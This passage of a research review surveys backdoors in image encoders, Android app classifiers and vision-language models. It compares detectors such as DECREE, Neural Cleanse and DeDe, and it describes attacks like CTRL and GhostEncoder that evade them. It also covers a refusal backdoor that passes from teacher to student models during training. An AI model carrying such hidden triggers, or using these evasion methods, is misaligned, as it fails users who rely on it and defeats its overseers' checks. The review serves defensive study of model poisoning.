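Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch that leads to a particular label, but an encoder has no labels, so Feng and colleagues scanned classifiers built on the encoder instead. The attack's target was a house number, and Neural Cleanse flagged the house-number classifier, whose anomaly index of 2.18 was above the alarm level of 2. It did not flag the classifiers of objects and traffic signs built on the same encoder, which had indexes of 1.23 and 1.49.

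The detector DECREE looks for a patch that gives all pictures almost the same embedding. It relies on a trigger making embeddings much more similar in a backdoored encoder than in a clean one. In a clean encoder, the trigger raised the average cosine similarity between embeddings of random CIFAR-10 pictures from 0.22 to 0.29, where 1 means they point in the same direction. In a backdoored encoder, it raised the similarity from 0.24 to 0.99.

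DECREE therefore searches for the smallest patch that brings the average similarity above 0.99, and then computes

score = ‖m‖₁ / ‖x̂‖₁

Here m is the patch's mask and x̂ is the largest possible picture, so the score is roughly the share of the picture that the patch covers. A score below 0.1 counts as a detection. The search takes 15 to 20 seconds on a small encoder and does not require a classifier or the encoder's original training pictures.

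Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 333 encoders backdoored with patch triggers and 111 clean ones. It caught 330 of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of the clean ones. They also designed an attack that evaded DECREE, but the attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 69.9%.

The detector failed against CTRL, an attack that spreads a faint trigger over the whole image by changing its frequencies. CTRL scored about 0.23, well above the level below which the detector raises an alarm. This fits the method's assumptions, since a small patch may not be able to imitate a change that covers the whole image.

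Wang and colleagues argue that DECREE would also miss GhostEncoder, but they report no DECREE score for it. One of their reasons is that GhostEncoder succeeds less than 99% of the time, while the backdoored encoders in Feng and colleagues' main tests all succeeded at least that often. This reason is weak, because DECREE also caught a version of the evasive attack that succeeded 93.6% of the time. Their better reason is that GhostEncoder's trigger covers the whole picture.

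They tested SSL-Cleanse, a defence that tries to recover the trigger and then remove its effect. They gave it the real triggers, which a defender would not have. The attack success rate on STL-10 fell to 7.75%, but accuracy on clean images fell from about 76% to 24%, so the repaired encoder was almost useless.

### Checking each picture with DeDe

A user who can't tell whether an encoder is safe can still check its input pictures. In *DeDe*, Hou, Li and Yao (2024) trained a decoder to rebuild a picture from its embedding and a few small pieces of the original. If a picture of a cat with a trigger has the embedding of an aeroplane, the decoder tends to produce something like an aeroplane, or a muddled image, and the large difference from the input reveals the trigger.

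The table covers attacks on ordinary encoders and on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. AUC is the chance that a triggered picture has a larger rebuilding error than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The "AUC, other pictures" column is for decoders trained on a different set of pictures from the one used to plant the backdoor. For the last two columns, 1% of the downstream classifier's training pictures also carried the trigger.

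| Attack | Trigger | AUC | AUC, other pictures | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, DeDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | Patch | 0.981 | 0.993 | 100.0% | 1.3% |
| DRUPE | Patch | 0.997 | 0.976 | 100.0% | 2.1% |
| CLIP Backdoor | Patch | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| CTRL | Invisible | 0.912 | 0.911 | 95.4% | 4.8% |
| BadCLIP | Invisible | 0.925 | 0.798 | 98.3% | 30.5% |

DeDe was less reliable against the two triggers that Hou and colleagues classify as invisible. They also adjusted the decoder's training specifically for CTRL, which a defender could not do without expecting that attack.

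DeDe's false alarms would be a problem in practice. For CTRL, it caught 87.2% of triggered pictures and flagged 12.8% of clean ones. If 100 of 10,000 incoming pictures had the trigger, those rates would give 87 correct alerts and about 1,270 false ones. Even these rates may be optimistic, because a defender doesn't normally know how many triggered pictures to expect. In most of the published results, the detection and false-alarm rates add up to 100%, which means that the threshold flagged half the pictures in a test where half were triggered.

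The undefended success rates also depended on whether the downstream classifier's training pictures were poisoned. When they were all clean, the patch attacks still succeeded at least 96% of the time, but CTRL fell to 63.8% and BadCLIP to 11.7%, close to the 10.2% measured without any attack. In these tests, the invisible triggers worked well only if the attacker could also poison the user's data. Keeping that data clean was a better defence against BadCLIP than using DeDe.

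### Models inside Android apps

Many phone apps contain their own image models, which people can often copy from the app's files. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025) collected 38,387 apps and extracted 89 models from 66 of them. They attacked the 11 image classifiers whose purpose and labels they could identify, including ones for traffic signs, banknotes, retinal diseases and pneumonia. They retrained each model on pictures with a hidden-string trigger.

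The average attack success rate was 96.38%, and the lowest was 86.39%. A visible white square averaged 95.34%, so using a fainter trigger did not lower the average success rate. Average clean accuracy fell only from 91.22% to 91.15%, though the pneumonia model's accuracy fell by nearly five points.

Wei and colleagues are the only group in this section to report standard similarity scores. Their trigger had a PSNR of 27.39 dB on traffic signs and 26.40 dB on ImageNet, and scored 0.910 and 0.932 on a version of SSIM that compares images at several sizes. Those PSNRs correspond to typical pixel changes of 11 and 12 levels, about the same as in the original hidden-string attack, which briefed viewers detected two thirds of the time. The comparison with other attacks makes the trigger seem less visible than it is, because the random noise that Wei and colleagues call the "Invisible Attack" changed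 pixels by 23 to 27 levels.

Wei and colleagues did not run any backdoor detector on the altered models or test how an attacker would get an altered app onto somebody's phone. They recommend preventing people from copying models, for example by encrypting the model and its list of labels, or by masking its weights until the app runs. These steps would make the attack harder to prepare, but they would not help a user find out whether a model already has a backdoor.

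### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question or instruction and replies in text. The attacker may want a particular phrase, a false description or a refusal to answer. Since there is no single wrong answer to count, researchers need a rule for deciding whether a reply counts as a successful attack. Users see the reply, but they may mistake a refusal for ordinary caution.

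*As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* is about backdoors that pass from one such model to another. A student model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher model which words the teacher considers likely. If the teacher has a backdoor that makes it refuse to answer, the student can acquire the backdoor without ever being given an example of a refusal. Another language model judged whether each reply was a refusal, and its judgments matched people's on 98.2% of a sample.

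The backdoor appeared abruptly as the share of triggered pictures in the student's training data grew. In one pair of LLaVA models, a 10% share gave an attack success rate of zero and 12.5% gave 99.4%. Near the threshold, a model might or might not learn the backdoor. For one pair of Qwen models, three runs averaged 66.5% with a standard deviation of 57.6, which is consistent with two runs near 100% and one at zero. The backdoor also appeared suddenly during training. In another test, there was no sign of it after 150 steps, but the attack success rate was about 90% after 200.

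The paper attributes this to the student's own behaviour. At first the student almost never refuses, so it learns very little from the teacher's preference for refusing. Once refusals become somewhat more likely, it learns faster and starts to write them, which exposes it to more of the teacher's influence.

An early test, or a single run, can therefore miss a backdoor that appears later. Filtering out refusals during training didn't stop the backdoor either, and its success rate was still between 78% and nearly 100%. In a variant with a faint texture over the whole picture, the student trained only on clean public pictures, yet one Qwen student refused 73% of triggered pictures and 5% of clean ones. The cause is not fully clear, but even on clean pictures, the backdoored teachers gave refusals a higher probability than normal teachers did. A defender might be able to measure this difference,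 though the paper doesn't test it as a detector.

The paper calls its triggers stealthy but gives no similarity score and no test with viewers. The same gap affects other work on these models:

- *BackdoorVLM* (2025) compares attacks at a poison rate of about 1% and finds image triggers much less stable than text triggers. Barni and colleagues' stripes and the BadNets patch never passed 38%, while a blended pattern reached up to 100%.
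- *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports 100% for a blended pattern, on three sets of captioned photographs. People spotted blended patterns easily in the viewer studies described earlier, so neither result says much about invisible triggers.
- *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that an attack called TrojVLM works with "invisible" noise at three strengths, with standard deviations of 5, 10 and 20. If those are levels out of 255, the strongest is probably visible wherever it appears.

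### Would the trigger survive a camera?

Shin, Wang and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues all added their triggers to digital files. Printing and photographing such a picture would blur, recolour, tilt and resize it. Shin's noise looks especially vulnerable. STRIP fails to detect it because the trigger does not withstand large changes to the picture, and the same fragility would probably stop it from working on a print.

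Hidden strings have a better chance of surviving printing and photography. StegaStamp's decoder could read messages from photographed prints, and Wei and colleagues cite this robustness. But a backdoored classifier may rely on different features of the noise than the decoder does. StegaStamp's robustness also came from simulating printers and cameras during training, which Wei and colleagues don't mention when describing their encoder's training. A direct test would be to print pictures containing the trigger, photograph them and give the photographs to the backdoored model.

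Wei and colleagues give the example of a security camera that mistakes a rifle for a mobile phone when a trigger appears in the scene. Their trigger doesn't suit that case, because the encoder can compute the noise only after the camera has taken the picture.

The triggers that have worked through a camera lens, such as Gu and colleagues' Post-it and Jiang and colleagues' coloured filters, are visible to people. Reflections occur naturally in photographs, but Liu and colleagues added all of theirs by computer.

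### Real incidents

The attacks described here are researchers' own experiments. Even Wei and colleagues, who used models from published apps, attacked their own copies. None of these studies documents an invisible trigger being used against a working system, but the researchers weren't looking for such cases, so this is poor evidence that it has never happened.

Such a case would be hard to recognise. The model would pass its usual tests, the picture would look normal, and the error could resemble an ordinary mistake. An investigator would probably need the model and the original image file, because compressing or resizing the picture could erase the trigger.
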